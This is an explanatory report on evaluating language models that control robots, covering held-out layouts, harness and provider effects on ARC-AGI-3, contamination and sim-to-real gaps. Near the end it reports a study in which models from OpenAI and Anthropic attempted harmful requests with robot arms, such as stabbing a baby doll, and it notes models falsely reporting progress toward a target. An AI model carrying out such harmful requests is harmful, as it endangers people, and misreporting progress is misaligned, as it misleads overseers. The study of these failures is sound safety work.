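A designer has to hold out of training whatever the policy is claimed to generalise to. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also describes training π0.5 further on demonstrations of five kinds of change in eight tasks. On other tasks with the same kinds of change, the policy's average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tasks with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a changed camera, success reached only 20.8%. Training on a kind of change can therefore improve performance on new tasks, but these results are not evidence about kinds of change that were absent from training.

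Developers can tune a model to a public set without retraining it. They rewrite prompts, adjust the harness and keep whichever version scores best. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions on the 20 layouts from the earlier example, with five trials per layout. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best of the ten would, on average, look about 6 points better than it is.

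A designer can limit tuning to the benchmark's layouts by publishing some for development and keeping others private. Each private layout should differ from the public ones in a way that tests the benchmark's claim, such as a new locking pattern and not just a new colour. Each system should run on the private set only once, with its prompt and harness already fixed, because repeated submissions let developers tune to that set too. The designer can use a generator to replace the private layouts from time to time, and rerun a few older models on the new ones to check whether the difficulty has changed.

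## Testing more than one provider and model version

Testing on many layouts doesn't show whether a result holds for other models. Zenkri and Brock used o1 on the robot and GPT-4o in the simulator, both from OpenAI. Their results describe those two models, with particular settings, at the time of the tests, not how language models in general respond to exact state descriptions or false reports. Zenkri and Brock acknowledge this and say they deliberately left out a comparison of providers.

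### What a narrow study can show

A study of one model can still refute a general claim. One model that reliably does worse with more accurate observations disproves the claim that they always help. GPT-4o's gain from false reports was large enough to disprove it. The slower progress of o1 with the exact state was not sufficient evidence, because it came from only ten episodes per channel.

A cause is also easier to investigate with one model, since the researcher can change only the observations. If Zenkri and Brock had spread their 210 simulated episodes over seven models, they would have had about four episodes per model at each noise level, too few to see where success peaked.

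Estimating how common a failure is requires testing more models. If five randomly sampled models all show the failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that at least 55% of all models do, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. In practice, the models tested aren't a random sample, and those from one provider probably share training data and methods. Five models from one provider therefore provide weaker evidence about language models in general than one model from each of five providers.

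### How providers differ

Two models with nearly equal scores, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on RoboColiseum, may still respond differently to the same change in a test.

Berman and colleagues varied how much models reasoned before acting and found that the effect depended on the model. When the models wrote controllers for legged robots, extra reasoning significantly helped GPT-5.4 but no other model. On the robot-arm tasks, it made no major difference to any Claude model but had a significant effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. If they had tested only Claude models, they might have concluded that reasoning hardly matters for controlling a robot.

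Models from the same provider can also differ in this way. When the models steered a four-legged robot through a trained controller, Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4, whether it used no reasoning, a fixed reasoning budget or the maximum. Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, scored 40.2 at its low reasoning setting and 54.1 at its maximum. Anyone who tested it only at the low setting would have thought it no better than Opus 4.6.

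A designer who can test only a few models should therefore choose them from different providers, as EmbodiedLab did with seven agents from six providers, and test each at two or more reasoning levels. Testing more than one interface is also useful, since GPT-5.4 was good at training controllers but weak when it had to set the motor commands itself.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, the collection of turn-based games, shows how much a comparison can depend on the harness. The games involve no robot, but the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long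 conversations.

| Reasoning level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The most quoted scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, are the best for each and come from different reasoning levels. At the maximum level, the gap is 35.9 points. Changing the reasoning level shifted scores by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but only about 3 with the adapter, where scores were close to the ceiling. The adapter also cost less at every level. The best-scoring run cost $18,817 with the adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness.

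OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI said the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

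Preserved reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. With reasoning set to "none", Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score by 61.5 points. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled the conversation history.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead on that harness, but by 55 percentage points instead of 92.

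The choice of harness can even change which model ranks first. This table combines the Standard scores that Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports with the higher scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results*, which appear to come from provider adapters:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

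Fable leads by 11 points with the Standard harness, while Astra leads by 2 with the adapters. The adapters raised scores by 16 to 48 points, so no fixed correction can convert a score from one harness to the other.

### Equal conditions or best conditions

If every model runs in a common harness, with the same information and interface, a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models than from the providers' engineering. A common harness also keeps developers from building their own knowledge of a task into the software. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a hand-crafted harness with which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The concern about built-in knowledge applies less to OpenAI's memory settings, which contain nothing about the games.

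The argument for provider-specific harnesses is that they test models as people use them. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so it recommends that evaluators do the same. A harness that discards this reasoning tests the model in a condition its users would rarely encounter. Anyone deciding whether a robot is useful or dangerous also needs to know what the model can do at its best.

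A common harness isn't necessarily neutral either. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize connected to the models through an older type of interface that lacked some features.

Small technical differences between providers can affect a comparison even when researchers try to treat every model alike. Berman and colleagues used the same tasks, prompts and scoring code for all twelve models, with a small adapter for each provider's software. But Azure, one of the services that host OpenAI's models, silently limited requests to 50 images, so they had to exclude it. Otherwise GPT-5.4 might have lost part of its history in long episodes and seemed to have a poor memory. They also kept all the earlier camera frames for every model, because Anthropic's software couldn't delete old images turn by turn.

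A common harness also doesn't have to be minimal. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against past moves and use it to plan. With this harness, Claude models scored 99% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because when a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They also had access to the public games while they built the harness.

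A reasonable compromise for a robot benchmark is to fix the observations, control interface and interaction budget, but let each provider's software manage the model's memory. The designer can then run every model in a common harness on some of the same layouts and report both sets of results, clearly labelled. If there is only enough money for one approach, a common harness is better for comparing models, and provider-specific software is better for estimating what a deployed robot could do. Every provider should get the same development layouts and deadline for adapting its software.

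### Results go out of date

Every frontier model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The best Standard score rose to 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% with Fable 5.2, released in November. Anyone who had concluded in May that frontier models couldn't learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong by September.

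A newer version can also be worse at some things. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had similar overall scores when they steered the four-legged robot. But Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, while its score for finding a way around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. A finding about either ability would need to be retested on the newer version, even though the overall score barely changed.

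The number of attempts also affects how model versions compare. On the pendulum and pinball tasks, most newer Claude models did about as well as older ones on the first attempt and did better only on later attempts. A benchmark with one attempt per task could have missed most of this progress.

Two model versions with nearly the same name may be quite different. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* lists differences between the o3 model OpenAI released and the preview ARC Prize had tested earlier. The released model could process images, had less computing power available when answering, and had extra training for chat and other products, so the preview's score wasn't a score for the released model.

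A provider can also withdraw a version, change a default setting or update a model without changing its name. The reasoning level affected Astra's Standard score so much that a new default level could look like a large change in ability. Published numbers can change too. Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of its metrics for Astra after the launch, so it helps to keep a dated copy of any score used for comparison.

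Many conclusions in this field come from experiments with o1 and GPT-4o and need to be tested on other models. Two obvious candidates are the findings that false reports were beneficial in the Lockbox and that GPT-4o scored no lower on EmbodiedBench's household tasks without images.

A rerun should include the old model if it is still available. If researchers test only the new model and the effect disappears, they can't tell whether the model or something in the set-up caused the change.

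### What to record

For every run, a researcher should save:

- the model's full identifier, including any version date, and the date of the run
- the company that hosted the model, and the numerical precision for an open-weight model
- the reasoning level, token limits and other settings, including those left at their defaults
- whether the harness kept, summarised or dropped earlier reasoning, messages and images
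- the prompts, the harness code and the simulator version
- every request, reply, error and retry

The host matters because companies may serve the same open-weight model in different forms. Berman and colleagues used a single host for Kimi K2.6 because other hosts ran it at lower precision, which saves memory but can change the model's answers.

These records help explain a change in scores, but researchers can't tell from them whether a provider has altered a model behind the same name. To help detect such a change, researchers can download an open-weight model and run the same weights in every round of testing, on the same hardware with the same software. If its score holds steady while a hosted model's drops, the hosted model or its service has probably changed. If both drop, the cause is more likely to be the simulator, the harness or the scoring code.

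The reference model's success rate has to be far enough from 0% and 100% to leave room for both drops and improvements. Smaller open models may need easier tasks to reach that range. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, succeeded in only 8.6% of EmbodiedLab runs.

The check also needs many episodes. With 100 independent episodes per round and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only a change of 14 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Using the same layouts and random seeds in every round makes smaller changes easier to detect.

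### Tasks the model has already seen

A model may do well on a public task because its training data included the task, a solution or a discussion of it. OpenAI told ARC Prize that o3-preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize publishes some tasks to teach the format, so training on them isn't necessarily improper. But it makes the model's score hard to compare with that of a model that never trained on them.

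One remedy is to invent a new task. Balancing a pendulum and controlling a hopping robot are standard exercises in textbooks and code libraries, so Berman and colleagues added TwinFlipper, their pinball game, in which a model can't get a good score by reproducing a pendulum controller from its training data. The score is the total time that the ball spends above a certain height without touching anything, before it falls past the flippers. A series of controlled bounces keeps the ball in the air much longer than the obvious approach of slamming it upwards.

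A low score on a new task doesn't prove that a model had memorised the old ones, because the new task may be harder. A designer could check this by having people, or a conventional learning program trained from scratch, try both the old and new tasks. A task also stops being new once its developers publish it. Berman and colleagues plan to release their code, after which later models could train on TwinFlipper.

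Keeping tasks private protects them for longer, but not completely, because testing a hosted model sends the images and instructions to its provider's servers. ARC Prize therefore requires providers to agree not to retain the data, and calls the tasks it uses for these tests "semi-private" because some could still leak. It also replaces the benchmark roughly once a year and compares scores on public and semi-private tasks.

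That comparison can be hard to interpret. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games because it considers the public ones harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This could be because Sol had seen material about the public games, but there are only 25 of them, so the difference could also be chance.

### Who runs the test

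Many people who build these benchmarks work for companies with an interest in the results. Anthropic ran the twelve-model robotics study, which included six of its own models. The robotics company XDOF runs Ember-0, and the robot maker Galbot published one of the main studies of Astra. Developers know their own models best and can often test them before release. But they also choose the tasks, prompts and settings, and can unintentionally favour what they know works.

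Having a stake in a result doesn't make the result wrong. Berman and colleagues reported several results unflattering to Anthropic, including GPT-5.4's lead in training a pinball controller. OpenAI had an obvious reason to blame the harness for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra also found that the harness had a large effect. Those independent tests are better evidence than OpenAI's experiment alone.

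ARC Prize also has ties to the companies it tests, since AI labs are among its donors. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score and quoted praise from ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt. ARC Prize published the 62.7% score on the same day.

Its testing policy has several safeguards that a robot benchmark could copy. It names its donors and gives them no access to private tasks. Staff with a personal interest in a lab take no part in decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results. Sponsors can't delay publication, and outside academics review the methods but not each result.

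Written rules are useful only if readers can compare them with what happened. ARC Prize's policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, but the published Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. A company that builds its own benchmark can allow such checks by fixing its rules in advance, publishing the logs of every run, and paying an outside team to repeat some episodes with models from several providers.

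## What physical robots show that simulators do not

Most of the results so far come from simulators. Models from several providers could all do well in a simulator and still fail on a physical robot. Roboticists call this difference in performance the sim-to-real gap.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026) reports success rates above 95% for GPT-6 Astra on several simulated benchmarks. On physical robots, the same model failed all 11 of its attempts to insert a plug. The physical tests also had different tasks, less preparation and a different time limit, so the use of real robots may explain only part of the gap.

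### Twelve simulated benchmarks

Astra was tested on 12 simulated benchmarks: five with robot arms on a table, two with robot hands, one with a humanoid, one with long household activities and three in navigation. Where a benchmark had training data, Astra first used it to write a "knowledge package" of notes, example movements, pictures, helper programs and recovery procedures, which stayed the same for every test episode. On most benchmarks, Astra could take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

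Under these conditions, Astra scored above 95% on the LIBERO family and on SIMPLE, the humanoid benchmark. It reached about 90% on two of the navigation benchmarks, 87.3% on DexJoCo, which uses robot hands, and 81.9% on RoboDojo. Success was lowest on long navigation routes. Even with the standard number of steps, Astra nearly doubled the best published success rate on DexJoCo and on LIBERO-Ultra-Long. However, a LIBERO-Ultra-Long episode lasted almost two hours and used about nine million tokens.

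The remaining failures help in judging the physical tests, because some problems that look like effects of the real world had already appeared in simulation. In one RoboDojo task, Astra had to hang a mug on a peg. It treated the overlap between the handle and the peg in the camera image as proof that the mug was hanging, but the mug ended up on the table. In another, it put away a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, then went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

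### Eight physical robots

The physical tests used three single arms, a two-armed robot with grippers, another with humanlike hands, two wheeled robots with arms, and a Unitree G1 humanoid. Astra got no demonstrations and had no ready-made skills such as "pick" or "insert". It usually received a human-written description of things like joint limits, camera positions and safety rules, and on some robots also advice such as where to grasp an object.

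A time limit, normally 60 minutes, replaced the step limit. An operator held an emergency stop throughout, and a person judged the result by looking at it. The intervals in this table are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the reported counts:

| Physical task | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 74% to 99% |
| Folding cloth (one arm) | 2 of 4 | 15% to 85% |
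| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 | 0% to 26% |
| Navigating and searching (wheeled robot) | 9 of 23 | 22% to 59% |
| Picking up and dropping an object (humanoid) | 2 of 3 | 21% to 94% |
| Turning, approaching and stopping (humanoid) | 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |

The samples are small, but the difference between rigid objects and plugs is far too large to be due to chance. The other rows show little more than that the task is possible and that Astra sometimes fails at it.

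On the robot with humanlike hands, Astra failed all three grasping attempts when it had to work out the finger movements itself, and succeeded in all three when a person had written grasping routines for it. If the routines made no difference, all three successes would still fall in one condition and all three failures in the other about one time in ten. The result suggests that the success of a "zero-shot" robot can depend on an expert's work beforehand.

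In one task, Astra also used one arm's camera to guide the other arm. It had to put a flower in a vase, but the gripper held the stem from above, so that arm's wrist camera couldn't see the mouth of the vase. With a single arm, Astra dropped the flower beside the vase, but with two, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. Demonstrations rarely teach this skill because the people who record them by remote control usually watch the scene directly and have no reason to move a robot's camera for a better view.

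### How much of the drop comes from reality

Let $S_1$ be a model's success rate in the simulator under the benchmark's conditions, and $R$ its success rate on the physical robot. The drop between them has two parts:

$$S_1 - R = (S_1 - S_2) + (S_2 - R).$$

Here $S_2$ is the success rate in a simulated copy of the physical test, with the same task, preparation and time limit. Only $S_2 - R$ is the sim-to-real gap. The rest of the difference comes from harder tasks and stricter conditions.

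The study's main comparison has $S_1$ and $R$ but no $S_2$. Its RoboDojo results do show how much the conditions alone can change a score, since all of them come from a simulator:

| RoboDojo conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, up to ten times the steps | 81.9% |
| Demonstrations, standard steps | 29.7% |
| No demonstrations, standard steps | 15.6% |

The last two figures come from a separate experiment on the harness, so the differences are approximate. Still, Astra's score fell by about 66 percentage points with no physical robot involved. On four SIMPLE tasks, removing the demonstrations lowered its score by 20 points, from 90.8% to 70.8%.

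The physical trials most closely resembled the bottom row. They had no demonstrations, and their one-hour limit was not generous, since Astra averaged 55 minutes of computation per RoboDojo episode. The difference between the 81.9% and the physical results therefore mostly reflects the different rules.

Task difficulty accounts for some of the rest, because a plug has to line up with its socket almost exactly, whereas a block can land anywhere in a bowl. Astra's near-perfect record with rigid objects shows that moving to a physical robot doesn't by itself ruin its performance. In two of the 11 plug failures, an arm stopped with a joint collision fault, which is direct evidence that hardware contributed. The other nine may have had causes that a simulator would have reproduced.

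A simulated copy of the plug, socket and cameras would help settle this. If Astra also failed there, with the same instructions and an hour on a running clock, the task would be too hard for it in either setting. If it succeeded most of the time, the researchers could add realistic friction, force limits and camera noise one at a time to see which made it fail. The simulated test would also have to include any help that a person wrote for the physical robot, because that help could otherwise hide part of the gap between the two settings.

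### What the simulators left out

Several physical trials ended for reasons that had no equivalent in the simulated benchmarks:

| What simulators often omit or simplify | What happened on a physical robot |
|---|---|
| Limits on contact force | A gripper touched the table while folding thin cloth, and the arm's protective stop ended the trial |
| Heat and strain | Finger joints stalled under load during repeated grasps, and the hand reached 62 °C |
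| Motors that need to cool | An overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers |
| Time spent thinking | Astra spent about 90% of each humanoid run deliberating, and one manipulation trial took over an hour |
| Reflections | A robot dog headed for a glass door that reflected its target |
| Loose clutter | The dog caught its leg in a trash can and dragged it |
| People | An operator had to stay beside the robot to stop it in an emergency |

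These limits undermine persistence, the strategy that raised Astra's simulated scores the most. In a typical simulator, a hand works as well on the fiftieth attempt at a grasp as on the first. On the robot hand, each attempt added heat, and Astra had no direct measure of the load it was putting on the fingers. Its only protection was a temperature limit it had set itself. These problems arose within single sessions. Studying slower wear, such as a gripper loosening over several months, would take much longer.

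A protective stop is also harder to recover from than a missed grasp. Astra could plan around a bowl it had knocked out of place, but it could not clear a hardware fault. A benchmark that treats every collision as an ordinary failed movement will therefore overestimate how often an agent recovers.

Some of these omissions are design choices. A simulator can keep its clock running, stop an arm that hits something too hard, or model a motor's temperature. In the simulated apartment that the same researchers built, time passed while Astra thought, and a tap that it failed to turn off flooded the kitchen. Astra also opened the fridge with one arm without planning where the rest of its body needed to be. The door blocked its other arm from reaching the bacon, and when Astra let go, the door swung shut.

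Other omissions come from simplified physics. In BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of long household activities, bacon counts as cooked once its temperature passes a threshold, even if it later burns. An agent that leaves the pan on the heat could therefore pass in the simulator but burn the bacon in a real kitchen.

The strongest case for physical testing is that it includes problems nobody thought to simulate. For example, a designer may have no reason to add mirrors and glass to a simulated scene until they have seen a robot charge at a reflection.

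### A robot dog in an office

The examples of the reflection and the trash can are from Berman and colleagues, who followed their simulated tests with runs on a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. They could run only a few trials because one robot can make only one attempt at a time, and they report examples rather than success rates.

In the main task, the robot started about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, with its back to the table. The model had to find the table and walk the robot to within a metre of it. The models usually turned the robot until the table came into view and then walked it forward. As in the simulator, the most common mistake was stopping too soon. Older models also drifted off course and kept reporting that they were getting closer while the robot walked past the table.

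Grok 4.1 Fast's robot happened to start opposite a glass door. The model mistook the table's reflection in the glass for the table itself and sent the robot charging at the door. Someone stopped it before it did any damage. A simulated test would include this situation only if its scene had a glass surface in the right place and rendered the reflection.

The models also had to walk one loop around the office corridors using vision alone. Every model failed with every harness tried. Some failed to recognize an opening as the place to turn and walked past it. Others overestimated their progress when they had barely reached the next corridor, so they turned again and went back the way they had come. This fits the simulated results, in which models had trouble tracking their position and a text compass helped every model.

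The runs may also explain why crosshairs in the middle of the camera image made little difference in simulation. In the office, Claude Opus 4.6 used the crosshairs to notice that the corridor was drifting to the left and corrected its heading. But it also reasoned that the trash can was left of the crosshairs and therefore out of the way, when the can was directly in front of the robot. The robot dragged the can for a couple of metres before the researchers stepped in. If the crosshairs help with steering but hurt with obstacles, the two effects could easily cancel out in an average.

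A coloured depth overlay worked no better than it had in the simulator. At a bend in the corridor with plants and a water cooler, the model wrote about the colours in its reasoning but turned towards the obstacles.

The same weaknesses mattered in the physical and simulated runs. This is encouraging evidence that the simulator is useful for finding failures, but there were too few physical runs to show whether the failures were equally common in both.

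### Other tests on physical robots

Butter-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, is an early physical benchmark for language models. In October 2025, it tested how well models could direct a robot vacuum cleaner through the steps of bringing someone butter, such as finding the right package and waiting until the person had picked it up. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The robot had no arm, so clumsy grasping couldn't explain the low scores. The models had most trouble planning multi-stage routes and understanding what the people around them needed. Few simulated benchmarks include a person the model has to wait for.

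Those scores describe the models of 2025. A year later, demonstrations with physical arms were far more impressive. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was remarkably good. This shows that Astra can copy a picture with a physical arm, but one successful painting after several tries doesn't establish a success rate, and viewers see only the demonstrations that people choose to post.

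Toropov's tests on a physical two-armed robot provide more systematic evidence. As in simulation, the interface greatly affected scores. Astra scored 90% on the harder object-selection test when it controlled the robot directly from camera images, but only 25% on the simpler test when it had to choose from a set of ready-made movements based on text descriptions. Jev, the fast decision model, scored zero on the simpler test with the same ready-made movements. Toropov also had to adjust the camera-based set-up to cope with Astra's slow responses, which would have been unnecessary in a simulator that paused while the model responded.

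In October 2026, Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models control physical robot arms in its lab. Its simulated humanoid benchmark followed a month later. A difference between scores on the two benchmarks would not measure the sim-to-real gap, because the first uses an arm and the second a walking robot with two hands.

The Robot Intelligence Index, the ranking based on odds of beating π0, shows how quickly results are changing. In November 2026, nine of the ten highest-ranked systems were less than three months old. There had been no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August, but the leading system's odds on them then rose 21-fold in three months. Playground, which runs the index, also offers to evaluate other companies' models, so it has a commercial interest in the index being influential.

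Such gains are easier to picture as win rates, assuming the reported figures are ordinary odds. The leading system's overall odds reached 104 in November, which means it would win about 99% of comparisons with π0. Three months earlier, before the ninefold rise, its odds were at most about 11.5, or a 92% win rate. Most of the rise came from the system going from usually beating π0 to almost always beating it. However, a system can beat π0 on a task that neither of them does reliably.

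Playground reports that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. It projects that, if the pace since September holds, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading physical benchmark within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each. The projection is based on only three months of progress. Better models may learn to insert plugs, but motors will still overheat unless the models also finish sooner or use less force.

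### What simulation does better

Physical tests are slow to repeat. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 independent trials. If each trial takes an hour, an operator must spend 96 hours beside the robot to test one model on one task. The largest number of trials for any physical result in the Astra study was 23.

Simulation saves less money with language models than with conventional robot policies, because a language model costs about the same to run in simulation or on a physical robot. Toropov's physical episodes cost about $5 each, while a simulated LIBERO-Ultra-Long episode costs about $9 by the Astra study's rule of thumb of one dollar per million tokens. Simulation mainly saves on staff and equipment, since a laboratory can run a hundred episodes in parallel overnight without anyone having to pick up dropped objects.

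A simulator also has exact information for scoring. On a physical robot, a person usually has to judge success, such as whether a plug is fully in. Software that judges success from images isn't yet a good substitute. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* cites a test on assembly tasks in which such software reached at most 60% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But exact information doesn't guarantee a fair scoring rule. In one benchmark, the agent is told to put three condiments in a box, but it fails if the soy sauce or vinegar bottle isn't upright, a requirement that isn't in the instructions.

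Simulation's greatest advantage for research is perhaps that it allows controlled changes. In RoboColiseum, the researchers could remove one kind of feedback and restart from the same scene. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that removing the comparison between requested and actual movements increased Astra's average episode from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without depth readings, Astra made more movements but finished sooner on average. In another test, a model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both arms after a hint to hold it by the handles. On a physical robot, a slightly different starting position or a change in the light could produce a similar difference.

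The same goes for sensor faults. Physical cameras get dirty, but at unpredictable times. RoboColiseum added image noise and simulated an obstructed lens. According to 华尔街见闻, Gemini 4 Argon's score fell by 0.26 and Astra's by 0.32, far less than GPT-6.1 Sol's. This matters to anyone who plans to deploy either model on a robot, and ordinary physical trials might take a long time to reveal it.

Some tests are acceptable only in simulation. Bhamidipaty and colleagues could run their scenario with a toddler and a knife 100 times because no real child was involved. Physical tests of dangerous behaviour have to use substitutes, as in experiments where researchers asked robot arms to stab a baby doll and to mix hazardous chemicals. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to carry out such requests without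 any trick to bypass their safeguards. The physical arms showed that a model's willingness to comply can turn into movement. But a test with a doll can't show how a model would respond to a child who cries or runs away.

### Whether simulated scores predict physical ones

If simulated scores reliably predicted physical ones, a designer could do most of the testing in simulation and check only a few results on a robot. SIMPLER (2024) tested whether they do for robot policies by recreating scenes from physical robot tests in simulation, and found a strong correlation between simulated and physical success.

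It also measured ranking errors with mean maximum rank violation. Let $r_i$ be the physical success rate of policy $i$. For each policy, take the largest difference $|r_i - r_j|$ between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there are none. The measure is the average of these values over all policies. Suppose a simulator ranks three policies and reverses only one pair. If the physical success rates of that pair differ by 2 points, the result is $(2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.3$ points. If they differ by 40 points, it is 26.7. The measure is therefore large only when the simulator's mistakes would lead someone to choose a much worse policy.

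A perfect ranking can still go with very inaccurate success rates. These numbers are invented:

| Policy | In the simulator | Physical robot, first case | Physical robot, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 88% | 9% |
| B | 70% | 71% | 7% |
| C | 50% | 49% | 5% |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly in both cases, so there are no rank violations. In the second case even the ordinary correlation is 1, because every physical rate is exactly a tenth of the simulated one. But policy A is nearly ready to use in the first case and useless in the second.

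If a simulator ranks systems in the same order as physical tests do, that is enough for choosing between two models or two versions of a harness. But deciding whether a robot may work near people, or estimating how often someone will have to rescue it, requires the physical failure rate itself.

A simulator can also rank policies correctly by luck, especially when there are few of them. Three policies have only six possible orders, so a simulator with no predictive value would get the order right one time in six. With five policies, the chance is one in 120. The physical success rates are also estimates. If each comes from ten trials, two similar policies may swap places when the test is repeated, so an apparent ranking error in the simulator could come from the physical data.

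According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, earlier studies had shown that simulators can predict physical results for short tabletop tasks, including a few with soft objects, but had not shown this for long household activities. Small errors in the simulated physics have more time to build up in a long activity. A badly modelled hinge might let an agent open a cupboard that it couldn't open in a real kitchen, and everything it did afterwards would count as evidence of its ability.

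Language models can respond much more slowly than the policies tested in SIMPLER and similar work, and this can make a simulator's rankings wrong even if its physics are perfect. Suppose that one model succeeds in 80% of simulated episodes but takes two minutes to compute each movement, while another succeeds in 70% and takes five seconds. A simulator that pauses during computation ranks the slower model first. On a physical robot with an hour for each task, the slower model gets at most 30 movements and might finish far fewer episodes than the faster one.

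## Running a real-world evaluation

Two tests of the same model on the same robot can give very different results. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an online service that lets researchers test their models on its robots. In the team's experience, a success rate can change from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, even when the objects, task and model stay the same.

They traced some of this variation to the person setting up the scene. When a model's developers set it up, they noticed where the robot tended to succeed and placed the objects there, which raised the model's scores. Testers who had only just read the instructions got unstable results, partly because they didn't know how much to vary the objects' positions. A good procedure removes as much of this variation as possible and spreads the rest evenly across the models.

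### Before the first trial

The first step is to write down the claim, because it determines what the test has to vary. The next is to fix the tasks, layouts, interaction budget and number of episodes.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes tests of robot policies in simulation and on hardware. The researchers aimed for tasks with success rates of about 50%, since a task that all models pass or all models fail can't show which is better. A short pilot on layouts not used in the evaluation can show whether the difficulty is about right.

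Every model should face every layout equally often. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) compared two shirt-folding policies that succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had started from the easy positions more often, it could have looked much better than the other.

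The success criteria also have to be clear in advance. Three researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two considered this a failure and the third a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and someone else apply them, because this exposes ambiguous wording.

Finally, the designer needs a rule for ending each episode and another for ending the study. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when one model is ahead will too often find a difference that isn't real. Sequential tests allow repeated checks and, as *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) points out, can save money by letting the study stop once the evidence is sufficient. The researcher has to choose the test before the trials begin.

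### Running a session

Each session begins with calibration, which means checking that the arm and cameras are where the software assumes they are. A scripted routine can touch a few marked points and pick up a block from a fixed position. Repeating the routine at the end shows whether anything has moved.

A small change to the lab can greatly affect a policy's results. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After they reorganised their lab, it failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. If its true success rate were still 65%, it would fail all eight attempts in only about one in 4,400 such tests.

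For each layout, software should then randomize the order of the models, and every model should run before the operator sets up the next layout. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses this method so that changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention affect all policies about equally.

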